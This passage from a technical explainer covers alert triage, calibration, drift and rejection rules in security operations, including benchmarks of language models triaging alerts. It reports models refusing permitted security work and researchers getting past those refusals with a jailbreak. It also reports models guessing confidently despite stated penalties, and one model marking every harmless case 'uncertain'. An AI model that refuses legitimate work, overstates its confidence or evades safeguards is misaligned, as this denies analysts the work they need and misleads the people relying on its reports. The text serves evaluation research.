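Drift breaks the assumption behind the 10-in-201 argument. If a new malware family gets higher strangeness scores than last month's attacks did, its scores land in the top positions more often than the argument predicts. Chow's rule and the review rule have a similar problem, because a team that fitted its probabilities to old alerts is applying them to a different mixture. With learning to defer, the analysts can drift as well. Tests on malware and intrusion detectors have found losses of this kind.

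In Li's own tests under changed conditions, a cut-off set on one data set kept wrong automatic verdicts below 5% on another in all eight trials, but the share of attacks handled correctly without a person fell as low as 4.3%. The failures were mostly on the side of caution, which is mildly encouraging, but nobody had chosen the new data to defeat the cut-off.

A 1% miss rate is an average over the attacks in the calibration set, but attackers choose their methods. An attacker who finds a way to copy files that the model scores at 0.01% will use it every time, and the miss rate for that attacker is 100%. Collecting more of last year's attacks doesn't help, because the next attack isn't a random draw from them. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) therefore treats the choice of which alerts to investigate as a game in which the defender and the attacker each look for the best response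 to the other's strategy. Strategies in such a game can include chance. A SOC can easily do the same by reviewing some low-scoring alerts at random, so that a low score doesn't guarantee that an alert will be ignored.

Recalibrating every few weeks helps against slow drift, but it requires fresh labels. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* notes that feedback arrives only for cases that a person has reviewed, so automatically closed alerts provide no labels. If analysts never see alerts below 0.075%, the team learns nothing about the range where its most serious errors would be.

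### Auditing closed alerts

The random reviews also provide an audit that doesn't rely on the model at all. Draw n closed alerts at random and have analysts investigate them thoroughly. If a share m of all closed alerts are attacks, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − m)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that m is below 0.1%, the team needs that chance to be no more than 5% when m is 0.1%:

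0.999^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 2,995

The team must check about 3,000 closed alerts without finding an attack. If it finds one, it must expand the sample to about 4,700 and find no others. To show that attacks make up less than 0.075% of closed alerts, the review rule's threshold, it needs about 4,000 checks with no attacks found. At $30 each, 3,000 checks cost $90,000. A team that checks 100 alerts a week will take 30 weeks, during which the model, the network and the attackers may all change.

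If auditors recognise only 80% of the attacks they review, they must find none in about 3,750 alerts, instead of 3,000, to draw the same conclusion. The sample must also be random, because alerts that analysts reopened or customers complained about provide little information about the rest.

Even a clean audit does not show what share of attacks the software closes. In the SOC where 0.01% of alerts were related to attacks, software that closed every alert would be wrong on only 0.01% of them. It would have about a 74% chance of passing the 3,000-alert audit while catching nothing. To measure the share of attacks closed, the team needs to take known attacks, either from past incidents or staged by its own testers on the live system, and count how many reach an analyst.

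## Tests of malware and intrusion detectors that can decline to decide

Every rule for passing cases to people relies on new cases resembling the old ones used to set its cut-off. Malware is well suited to testing this assumption because researchers have large, dated collections of it. They can train a detector on one year's files, run it on later files, and count how many of its mistakes would have gone to an analyst.

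### Comparing a new file with past ones

Much of this work goes back to Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues published in 2017, and Transcendent, a 2022 revision by Barbero and colleagues. A classifier that has to choose between "harmless" and "malware" will choose one even when a file resembles neither. Both systems therefore check whether the file fits the class that the classifier picked. Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, describe the simplest version of Transcendent, which works as follows:

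1. Set aside some of the labelled files as a calibration set and train the classifier on the rest.
2. Give each calibration file a strangeness score, as in Li's procedure. For Windows programs, Barbero and colleagues also based it on the classifier's probability.
3. Let the classifier predict a class for the new file, and compute that file's strangeness score in the same way.
4. Among the calibration files of the predicted class, find the share that are at least as strange as the new file.
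5. Accept the verdict if that share reaches a cut-off. Otherwise, reject the verdict and pass the file to a person.

Suppose the calibration set contains 1,000 harmless files and the classifier calls a new file harmless. If 400 of the 1,000 are at least as strange as the new file, the share is 40%, and a system with a 5% cut-off accepts the verdict. If only 12 are, the share is 1.2%, and the system rejects the verdict. The share describes how well the file fits its predicted class. It isn't the probability that the verdict is right, since malware that looks like an ordinary harmless program would also get a high share.

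Each class has its own cut-off. In their Android experiments, Barbero and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the highest F1 score on accepted apps while rejecting fewer than 15%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.)

Even a 15% rejection rate can create far too much work. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google Play and that an average company can review 80 a day by hand. Rejecting 15% of 10,000 apps would produce 1,500 cases a day, nearly 19 times that capacity. To stay within it, the company could reject only 0.8%. At Axelsson's small site, 15% of the 1,020 daily alerts is 153, or about 13 hours of work at Erbacher's pace of 12 alerts an hour.

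Rejection rates may also exceed the calibrated limit under drift. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) point out in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* that Barbero and colleagues themselves saw this happen.

### Newer files and unfamiliar files

Yumlembam and colleagues tested rejection on Windows programs from three public collections. They trained a detector on 60% of EMBER, which dates from 2017 and 2018, used another 10% to calibrate it and set the cut-off, and tested it on the remaining 30%. They then ran it on BODMAS, a collection from 2019 and 2020, and on the UCSB collection, which consists mainly of packed programs. Packing compresses or scrambles a program's contents. Malware authors use it to avoid detection, and legitimate developers use it to protect their intellectual property.

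The detector combined decision trees with ten neural networks. With a simple cut-off on its calibrated probability, the published counts work out as follows:

| Test files | Wrong before rejection | Share rejected | Wrong among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER (same collection) | 0.5% | 9% | 0.03% |
| BODMAS (newer) | 0.9% | 20% | 0.05% |
| UCSB (packed) | 28% | 32% | 22% |

Rejection worked well on familiar files, catching 1,400 of the detector's 1,496 errors, although the detector would have been wrong about only one in 20 or so of the files sent to analysts. Without calibration, the detector accepted 147 errors instead of 96. However, the training and test files were split at random, so the detector had already seen files from the same months as the test files, which tends to inflate performance.

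The detector was still about 99% accurate on BODMAS, but the share of samples it rejected doubled. A team tracking only accuracy would have had no warning that its analysts' queue was about to double.

The detector did much worse on packed files, an unfamiliar kind of file, than on files newer than its training data, even though most of the packed files date from the same period as that data. It rejected a third of its verdicts on the packed files and was still wrong on more than a fifth of the rest.

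Nearly all of those errors were false positives. The detector called 84% of the harmless packed programs malware, and 22% of the malware verdicts it kept were wrong. Of the 7,745 harmless verdicts it kept, 23 (0.3%) were wrong. The detector would have done a lot of damage if it had quarantined files automatically. Using it to close cases would have been fairly safe, but it would have closed very few, because those 7,745 files were only 2.5% of the total.

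### Why a detector can be most confident about what it has never seen

A classifier learns a boundary between its classes, and its confidence usually reflects how far a file is from that boundary. That distance doesn't depend on whether the training data included similar files. For example, a hypothetical detector might count known warning signs and compute its raw score as z = −8 + 2 × (number of signs). A file with four signs gets a 50% probability of being malware, one with five gets 88%, and one with none gets 0.03%.

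New malware that works differently may show none of the signs. The detector then gives it the same 0.03% as an ordinary harmless file. That is below the 0.075% threshold in the earlier review example, so the software would close the case. The packed programs probably caused the opposite error. Packing changes features such as the mix of bytes in a file, and the detector evidently treated those changes as signs of malware.

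Directly measuring the distance from past examples doesn't always solve the problem. A method called CADE relies on the assumption that errors lie far from the centre of each class, but Herzog and colleagues found the opposite on recent Android apps. Of the 1% of verdicts with the highest confidence by CADE's distance measure, 16.8% were wrong, about twice the typical error rate of 8.1% for all verdicts. McFadden and colleagues note that malware evolves to mimic harmless apps, and a good mimic would sit close to the centre of the harmless class. Transcendent's check has the same weakness because it accepts any file that fits its predicted class well.

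Another approach is to compare the outputs of several models. The ten neural networks in the Windows tests started from different random values, so they may extrapolate differently to unfamiliar files, though they should mostly agree on files like those in training. If five networks give a file a 99% probability of being malware and the other five give it 1%, the average is 50%, the same as if all ten gave 50%. But strong disagreement suggests that the file is unfamiliar, while ten answers of 50% suggest that it is ambiguous.

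Yumlembam and colleagues used the networks' uncertainty as the strangeness score in Transcendent's procedure. On the packed files, the system then accepted 16% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 22.8% when it used ordinary probabilities. The error rate among accepted verdicts also depends on how many correct verdicts the system accepts. With ordinary probabilities and one neural network instead of ten, the procedure rejected 58% of the packed files, and 15% of the verdicts it accepted were wrong. If the new score kept about as many correct verdicts, about 11% of accepted verdicts would be wrong, which is an improvement but hardly good enough for unsupervised decisions.

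### Android apps from 2022 to 2024

Herzog and colleagues ran a longer test, training ten Android malware detectors on 67,953 apps from 2021 and evaluating them monthly from July 2022 to December 2024. About a tenth of the apps were malware. Each month, they retrained every detector using the labels of 400 apps, mostly those it had classified with the least confidence. They also simulated a team that could review about 400 apps a month, an average of 11.7% of new apps. They tried several ways of scoring confidence for some detectors, so they compared 16 scores in all.

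The 400 most uncertain apps contained between 17% and 31% of a month's errors, depending on the uncertainty score used, while a random selection would have contained 11.7%. In a month with 3,400 apps and the typical error rate, a detector would make about 275 errors. With one of the best scores, about 83 of these would go to analysts, who would find an error in roughly one of every five reviews. The other 192 would remain among the 3,000 accepted apps, for an error rate of 6.4% instead of 8.1%. A program that called every app harmless would be wrong about 10% of the time.

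Confidence did carry some information. DeepDrebin, a neural network, had the best overall error ranking. Among the half of the apps it was most confident about, it was wrong on 4.6%. A team would have to review the other half to get the error rate that low.

For nine of the 16 scores, handing the uncertain apps to analysts lowered F1 on the apps that remained. DeepDrebin's F1 fell from 38.5% to 31.1%. This happens when a detector is least sure about the apps it calls malware. Analysts then receive many correct detections, while the malware that the detector missed stays among the accepted apps. Analysts would presumably confirm most of those detections, so the team doesn't necessarily catch less malware, but they would spend much of their time on verdicts that were already right.

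Transcendent's check did better by this measure. A version that combines five splits of the training data raised DeepDrebin's F1 on accepted apps from 38.4% to 45.4%. But it put fewer of the errors among the 400 most uncertain apps, 26.7% compared with 30.3%. A team choosing between the two would first have to decide whether it cares more about how many errors analysts correct or how good the remaining automatic verdicts are.

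Every detector's F1 fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month, despite the monthly retraining. Thirteen of the 16 confidence scores also became poorer guides to errors. By the end, one gave wrong verdicts higher uncertainty than right ones only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Confidence can become a poorer guide even while F1 improves. On AndroZoo, an older collection, with 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month while the same measure of its error ranking fell from 76% to 46%.

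The analysts' workload drifted as well. Each month, Herzog and colleagues reset the threshold to a level that would have produced an average of 400 referrals a month over the previous six months. With 13 scores, the detectors then referred fewer apps than intended, and for 12 of those scores the shortfall grew over time, while the detectors' decisions were getting worse. In a test with less retraining, one of CADE's scores produced between 33 and 2,216 referrals a month against a target of 400.

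### Training a detector to reject

McFadden and colleagues built rejection into the training of their detector, DRMD, which uses reinforcement learning. DRMD classifies one app at a time as harmless or malicious, or rejects it, and then receives a reward or penalty. Verdicts on malware count ten times as much as verdicts on harmless apps, and verdicts on newer apps count more than those on older ones. If DRMD rejects an app it would have misclassified, it receives a reward equal to a tenth of the penalty it avoided. If it rejects an app it would have classified correctly, it receives a penalty of ten times the reward it gave up.

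Under these rewards, when DRMD would otherwise misclassify an app, switching to the opposite verdict earns the full reward, while rejecting the app earns only a tenth as much. A system with the true probabilities would therefore never reject an app. DRMD does reject apps, presumably because it learns those probabilities imperfectly, so its rejections are hard to interpret as a trade-off between errors and analysts' time.

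McFadden and colleagues tested DRMD on two collections of apps, one from 2021 to 2023 and the other from 2014 to 2018, training on the first year of each and testing on the rest. With 10,000 features describing each of the newer apps, DRMD declined to classify 45 to 80 apps a month, or roughly 1–2% of those arriving. With only 379 features, it declined to classify 556 to 655 a month, up to about 15%. McFadden and colleagues suggest this is probably because the smaller set contains less information. If so, collecting better evidence on each case could save analysts a lot of work.

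In the best of the tests with 10,000 features and no retraining, DRMD rejected 53 apps a month and had an average monthly F1 of 67.4% on the rest. A version that couldn't reject scored 60.8%. McFadden and colleagues also gave that version a conventional rule that rejected its most uncertain apps each month, with and without retraining. It had these average F1 scores on the newer apps:

| | No rejection | 400 apps rejected a month |
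|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 60.8% | 74.9% |
| Retraining on 400 newly labelled apps a month | 77.4% | 86.0% |

Retraining alone helped slightly more than rejection alone, and combining them worked best. Both need people, to review rejected apps and to label apps for retraining, but one review could serve both purposes.

DRMD performed poorly when rejected apps were its only source of new labels and each rejection carried a high penalty. It rejected fewer than five apps a month, which left it almost nothing new to learn from, and its F1 was 61%. When McFadden and colleagues topped up the labels to 400 a month, its F1 rose to 76%, although it still rejected only five apps a month. A SOC that wants its model to keep up with new attacks may therefore need to review more cases than the model rejects.

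Herzog and colleagues obtained much weaker results when they tested DRMD with 400 new labels a month. Its F1 was 43.5%, the highest of the ten detectors, and rejection raised it only to 43.6%. Of the 1% of its verdicts with the highest confidence, 13% were wrong.

### What public data sets leave out

Differences in the data probably explain much of that gap. Both groups took recent apps from a collection called Hypercube, but McFadden and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it, while Herzog and colleagues required only two and also included apps from 2024. Apps flagged by only two or three programs are presumably harder to classify. The training procedures also differed, which may account for some of the gap.

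Herzog and colleagues excluded apps flagged by exactly one antivirus program because their status is ambiguous. This makes the labels cleaner, but it removes many of the cases a team would most want an analyst to review. Antivirus verdicts can also change over time, and the tests assume that every label requested for retraining arrives promptly and is correct.

Results are much better on older collections. On APIGraph, whose test apps date from 2013 to 2018, DeepDrebin had an F1 of 92.8%, and the 400 most uncertain apps each month contained 71% of the errors. On Hypercube the figures were 38.5% and 30%, even though 400 apps were about 12% of monthly arrivals in both. The training procedures again differed somewhat, but a team that chose a rejection rule based on the APIGraph result could still find that it catches far fewer errors on data like Hypercube.

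Malicious cases are also more common in these tests than among a SOC's alerts. About half of the EMBER test files and about a tenth of the Android apps are malware, while real attacks made up between 0.01% and 2% of alerts in the SOC records and worked examples described earlier. In a SOC, most of the cases that a detector rejects are therefore likely to be harmless. The features also describe only the file, so they leave out who ran it, on which machine and for what purpose, which an analyst would normally want to know.

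No analysts took part in these tests, so every error referred to a person counts as caught. If analysts recognised 80% of the 83 errors in the example above, they would correct about 66 of the month's 275 errors, or 24%.

Jalalvand and colleagues tested learning to defer on the network intrusion dataset CICIDS2017, among other datasets. CICIDS2017 covers five days of staged traffic, so researchers can't use it to measure how a detector's performance changes over months. They can instead set a cut-off on one dataset and apply it to another, as Li did when naming attack techniques.

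## Tests of language models that triage alerts and state their confidence

A malware detector uses only the features its designers chose, such as the mix of bytes in a file. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read the alert itself, search the logs for related activity and write out its reasons, which is much closer to what a Tier 1 analyst does. Users can also ask it to state its confidence. That confidence matters a good deal because language models wrongly dismiss anywhere from none to all of the attacks, depending on the model and the test.

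### Alerts that arrive with their evidence

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SIABENCH, a collection of security tasks for language models. The researchers ran 11 models on it: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-Reasoner and three sizes of Llama 3.1. All date from 2025 or earlier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had been retired by October 2025.

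Four of the models took the alert-triage test. Each of its 135 alerts came with a recording of about 10,000 network packets, and the model could run analysis tools on the recording before deciding whether the alert was true or false.

| Model | Attacks recognised (of 55) | False alerts recognised (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
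| GPT-4o mini | 47 | 46 |

The best results are good, but 80 false alerts are too few to show how often GPT-5 would wrongly escalate false alerts in a real queue. A model that wrongly escalates 3.7% of false alerts would have a 5% chance of getting all 80 right. At Axelsson's small site, with about 1,000 false alerts a day, that rate would produce 37 needless escalations a day, alongside about 19 real ones.

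The task was also easier than triage in a SOC. For 100 of the 135 alerts, attack traffic and harmless traffic came from separate recordings, so a model could often answer correctly by working out whether the recording contained an attack at all. Many of the attacks were conspicuous, such as password guessing, scanning and flooding a server with traffic. Results were worse on full investigations, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions about each incident but got every question right in only 8 of 25 incidents.

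### Alerts that the model has to investigate

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) made the model find its own evidence. Their October 2026 benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack, through a working log system. GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model, received one alert at a time and had to choose which logs to search before escalating or dismissing it. The attack produced 225 of the 1,247 alerts.

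The researchers compared five common ways of organising the model's work. The simplest, a single prompt with up to three searches, did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The others were a longer chain of searches, a majority vote among three investigations, and two forms of self-review. The worst dismissed 70.2%. Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. One form corrected 16 wrong verdicts but overturned 79 right ones, and the other corrected 25 but overturned 132.

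The transcripts suggest that the model missed attacks partly because its searches often returned nothing and it tended to treat an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless. With the chain of searches, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when every search came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned records. It also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, even though nobody checks a dismissal.

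Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which uses the same model and the same logs but a different procedure:

1. An investigator makes up to five searches and commits to a verdict, citing the evidence for it.
2. A critic, which sees the verdict and the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, lists contradictions and missing evidence.
3. A judge decides, or orders another round of searches. Escalation requires concrete evidence of malicious activity. Dismissal requires evidence of a harmless explanation, or a search thorough enough to justify closing the alert.

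The share of attack alerts missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1% (7 of 225), and 95% of the alerts that AIDA escalated were real. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds.

The debate between the three roles probably explains little of the improvement in recall. The judge overturned 31 verdicts, all of them false alarms, so it didn't recover any missed attacks. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigator working alone caught 92.6% of the attacks, the same as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. Its precision was 91%, compared with 98% for the full system. The gain in recall therefore seems to come mostly from how the investigator gathers evidence, particularly from treating an empty search as inconclusive.

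The 3.1% figure calls for some caution because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and neither rule fired on any harmless activity in the sample. A one-line program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts from other rules. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same staged attack. A second staged attack, which used more varied methods, including data theft, is better evidence. With the same instructions, AIDA caught 19 of its 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones.

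### Fewer false alarms, but fewer attacks too

Canale obtained a much less encouraging result with newer models in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026). Canale simulated a large company's network, with 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled them. Detection software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model decided which alerts should reach an analyst.

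| | False alarms a day | Attacks that reached analysts (of 73) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 39 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 22 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 27 | 0.37 |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but also between 31% and 44% of the attacks that the detection software had found. Whether such a filter saves money depends on the base rate. In the earlier review example, a review costs $30 and saves $40,000 on average if the alert is an attack. With those figures, a filter with Gemini 4's error rates saves money only if there are more than about 460 false alerts for every real attack. It would have cost far more than it saved in Canale's simulation, where more than half of the alerts were real, but it would have saved money in the large SOC where 0.01% of alerts were related to attacks.

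Canale got better results by giving the model less to decide. In the revised design, the detection software produced cleaner alerts and a fixed policy sent the riskiest ones straight to analysts, so only 25 of the 127 attacks detected over three simulated periods depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without missing any of the 25. It missed four attacks in three new simulations, so catching all 25 was partly luck.

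### Why the results differ

| Test | Attacks among the alerts | Evidence | Attacks missed | False alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jajodia and colleagues, GPT-5 | 41% | supplied | 5% | 0% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, GPT-4.1, single prompt | 18% | the model searches | 40% | 0.1% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, GPT-4.1, AIDA | 18% | the model searches | 3% | 1.2% |
| Canale, Gemini 4 | 57% | supplied | 31% | 10% |

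The newest model in the table has one of the worst results, which is one reason not to read the table as a ranking of models. Another is that the tests differ in nearly every way. For example, Canale counts whole attacks, while the others count alerts. Comparisons within a single study are more useful because fewer things differ.

Language models can recognise many more attacks when they have access to more evidence. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes an experiment by the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment with GPT-5 mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B. When the models received an alert and a summary of the network logs, they recognised none of the malicious cases. When they could choose from a set of prepared log queries, they recognised 93% of them on average. The experiment used a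 single attack scenario with a made-up alert, so the exact figures may not carry over to other attacks. In Canale's simulation, withholding the tables that link people to their devices and accounts cut Flash-Lite's recall from 0.30 to 0.21.

The gap between the single prompt and AIDA shows that the prompt and the procedure around it also matter. The choice of model matters too. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five freely downloadable models, whose recall ranged from 9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 100% for Gemma 4 31B, although a third of Gemma's escalations were false alarms. Model size did not reliably predict performance. Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1, while GPT-OSS 120B, with about 13 times as many parameters as Qwen, found only 61% of the attacks.

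The harmless recordings in Jajodia and colleagues' main collection include ordinary audio, video and text traffic, whereas about half of Canale's false alarms came from activity designed to look like an attack, such as engineers responding to an emergency. A real SOC has its own mix of ordinary and attack-like activity, so a published accuracy figure is a weak basis for deciding which alerts a model may close there.

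### Three ways to get a probability from a language model

A SOC can get the probability of an attack from a language model in three common ways.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt calls for a one-word answer, either "attack" or "harmless", software can read the token probabilities of those two words. Suppose "attack" has a probability of 0.06 and "harmless" 0.54, with the rest spread over other words. Rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives a 10% probability of an attack. Temperature scaling can then correct such estimates if they are systematically too high or too low.

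Many commercial services do not return token probabilities. These probabilities are also less useful when the model writes out an investigation before its verdict. Once it has written "so this login is harmless", it gives the verdict "harmless" a probability close to 1, even if the investigation was poor.

A stated number is the easiest measure of confidence to get, because any language model can be prompted for one from 0 to 100. But the model generates the number the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the number may reflect patterns learned in training more than the evidence. Canale trained small models on example answers that all gave a confidence of 0.9, and the models then gave 0.9 for every alert.

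Measuring agreement across repeated answers means asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If four of five answers are "harmless", the agreement is 80%. Five answers can only produce multiples of 20%, which is far too coarse for a closing threshold such as 0.075%. The method also takes several times as much computation, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. The majority vote in Tsegai and colleagues' study dismissed 54% of the attack alerts.

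### Consistency, ranking and calibration

*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, October 2026) tested language models on threat reports, the long documents in which security companies describe past attacks. The models had to list the groups behind each attack, the software flaws they exploited and the techniques they used. The study compared the models' stated confidence with agreement across five answers; token probabilities were unavailable. On the test reports, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash found 81–98% of the correct items, but only 6–34% of the items they listed were correct. Their stated confidence was mostly above 80%. GPT-6.1-Sol, a more capable model, was about as badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.63 to 0.94.

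Part of this apparent overconfidence comes from the definition of a correct item. Only about 1% of the items counted as wrong had no support in the report. Roughly two-thirds were background, such as a flaw the report mentioned in connection with an earlier attack, and another fifth were relevant but not on the official list. A confidence of 90% may be reasonable for the claim that a flaw appears in the report but far too high for the claim that these attackers used it. The semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described could cause a similar confusion in triage.

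Qian separates calibration and ranking benefit (much the same as ranking quality) from consistency, meaning that the model gives the same answer when asked again. Agreement directly measures consistency, and Qian tested how much it helps with calibration and ranking benefit.

Agreement did help with ranking. Among the 30% of items with the highest agreement, precision was 12 to 23 percentage points higher than among all items, for both models and all three kinds of item. For attacker groups listed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, precision rose from 32% to 50%, while ranking by stated confidence added only 4 points. For GLM-5.3-Flash, stated confidence did better than agreement on the same task, so a team would have to test both. The top of a ranking can also be misleading. In one of Qian's rankings of attacker groups, 11 of the first 13 items were wrong.

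Agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence, though not well calibrated. For software flaws, its expected calibration error was 0.16 to 0.21, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 for stated confidence. On a newer set of reports, items with high agreement were still right more often than the rest. The old cut-offs no longer fitted, however, and Qian concludes that users must reset them for each collection.

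Consistent answers can also be wrong. Qian inserted one false sentence into each of 45 reports, linking the attack to an unrelated software flaw. The two cheaper models accepted the false claim in at least 43 of the 45, and they often repeated it across the five answers. In a SOC, a misleading log entry could have the same effect, and asking the model again would not reveal the error.

### Answering regardless of the penalty

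Even a good probability is no use if the model ignores it when deciding whether to answer. In January 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this on exam questions. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost λ points, a penalty that the prompt stated. As with Chow's rule, a model should answer only when its confidence c is high enough:

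c ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ)

The cut-off is 50% with a penalty of 1, 91% with a penalty of 10, and 99% with a penalty of 100.

Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, barely changed their behaviour as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100. On the hardest set of questions, their average stated confidence was between 51% and 94%, so at high penalties they should have declined most questions, but they answered nearly all of them. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

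Wang and colleagues got better results with a simple rule applied outside the model, which used the formula to discard any answer whose stated confidence fell below the cut-off. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 nano's average score from −0.69 to almost zero and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale where a wrong answer loses roughly 1 point. Every model still scored below zero, the score a program would get by never answering, because the models' stated confidence was too high.

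The penalties in a SOC can be far larger. In the review example, the software should close an alert only if it is at least 99.925% sure that the alert is harmless, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1,330. Writing "be careful, mistakes are expensive" in a prompt looks like a poor way to enforce this cut-off, but ordinary software outside the model can apply it.

Canale tried a rule of this kind, which let Flash-Lite close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the detection software rated the risk below 0.9. The rule recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite had removed, but raised false alarms from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. The rule gave little protection with the small models that always stated 0.9, because all their verdicts passed the confidence test. One of these models removed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict in the revised design.

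A newer model also guessed more often than it declined. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a quiz called AA-Omniscience in which a wrong answer cancels out a right one and declining carries no penalty. In the September 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort answered 67% of the questions correctly and scored 43 out of 100. This implies it got about 24% of the questions wrong and declined no more than about 9%.

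The quiz tests factual knowledge, so this result may not carry over to alerts. A low rate of wrong guesses also isn't enough on its own, because a model can achieve one by declining almost every question. The lowest rate in the same results, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The penalty for a wrong answer is only 1, which is mild by security standards, so a model scores best by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure.

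In the SIABENCH investigations, Jajodia and colleagues also found that abstention fell sharply between generations of a model. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions and answered 19% wrongly, while GPT-5 gave up on 0.4% and answered 15% wrongly. GPT-5 is clearly the better investigator, but a much larger share of its failures are wrong answers, which look like finished work. Some refusals have nothing to do with uncertainty. GPT-5 triggered policy-violation errors on some of the security material, and the researchers had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, to complete the test.

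Systems can also decline to decide too often. In the Oslo experiment, GPT-5 mini recognised every malicious case once it could query the logs, but it called every harmless case "uncertain", so it would have closed no cases. *When "Benign" Is Unverified* (Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a different kind of model to examine the memory of Windows computers. It sent 97.7% of cases to people, and still sent 95.3% with all its uncertainty checks switched off. The researchers also found that only the folder name identified their "benign" examples as benign, and that a set of standard detection rules flagged every one of them as suspicious. Calibration against such labels measures agreement with the folder names, which may be wrong.

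### A calibrated cut-off that missed its target

*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of whether calibration and an outside cut-off together can keep errors below a chosen limit. Laya is a small language model that gives a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. The test had five questions on each of 400 invented cases, a quarter of which were security incidents. The official answers came from another language model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model.

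As released, Laya was underconfident, with an average confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 77%. Temperature scaling with T = 0.47 reduced its ECE from 0.204 to 0.037 on cases not used in the fitting.

Nandakishore had set the rest of the procedure in advance. It used 1,000 of the answers to choose a calibration method and then find the lowest confidence cut-off at which no more than 10% of accepted answers were wrong, and the other 1,000 to test that cut-off. With a cut-off of 70%, 9.2% of accepted answers were wrong in the first half and 14.0% in the second. For a retrained copy of Laya with its own calibration data, the error rate rose from 8.7% to 10.3%.

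The error rate was higher on new answers than on the first half because the procedure had used the first half twice. It had chosen isotonic regression, which is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data. This method gave low confidence to answers that happened to be wrong in the first half, so those errors fell below the cut-off and the remaining answers looked safer than they were. Temperature scaling adjusts only one constant, so it can't fit chance patterns as closely. With it, a cut-off of 75% gave 9.4% errors on the first half and 10.0% on the second.

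A SOC can avoid the problem by using separate alerts for the two steps. It can also allow for chance by requiring the upper end of the estimated error range, not just the estimate, to stay within the limit. In Nandakishore's data, that rule would have raised the cut-off to 80%. The error rate would have been 10.1%, and Laya would have handled 53% of answers instead of 67%.

Confidence was still informative, since accepting the same number of answers at random would have raised the error rate by about 6 percentage points. But 26 of the 177 answers about security incidents that passed the 70% cut-off were wrong. One of them underrated an incident's severity but had a calibrated confidence of exactly 100%, so no cut-off would have sent it to a person.

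### What an empty search is worth

A model that is well calibrated on complete records can still be far too confident when information is missing. Nandakishore tested Laya on cases with parts deleted. Without the message thread, its accuracy on customer-service cases fell from 80% to 33%, while its average confidence fell by only 11 percentage points. Without the alert itself, its accuracy on security incidents was 50%.

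In a SOC, logs can be missing because a laptop was offline, because the system has already deleted old records, or because the model searched for the wrong machine name. Suppose that an alert has a 2% chance of being an attack. If the logs are complete, a search finds traces of 97% of attacks and finds nothing when the activity is harmless. After an empty search, the probability of an attack is

(0.02 × 0.03) ÷ (0.02 × 0.03 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.06%

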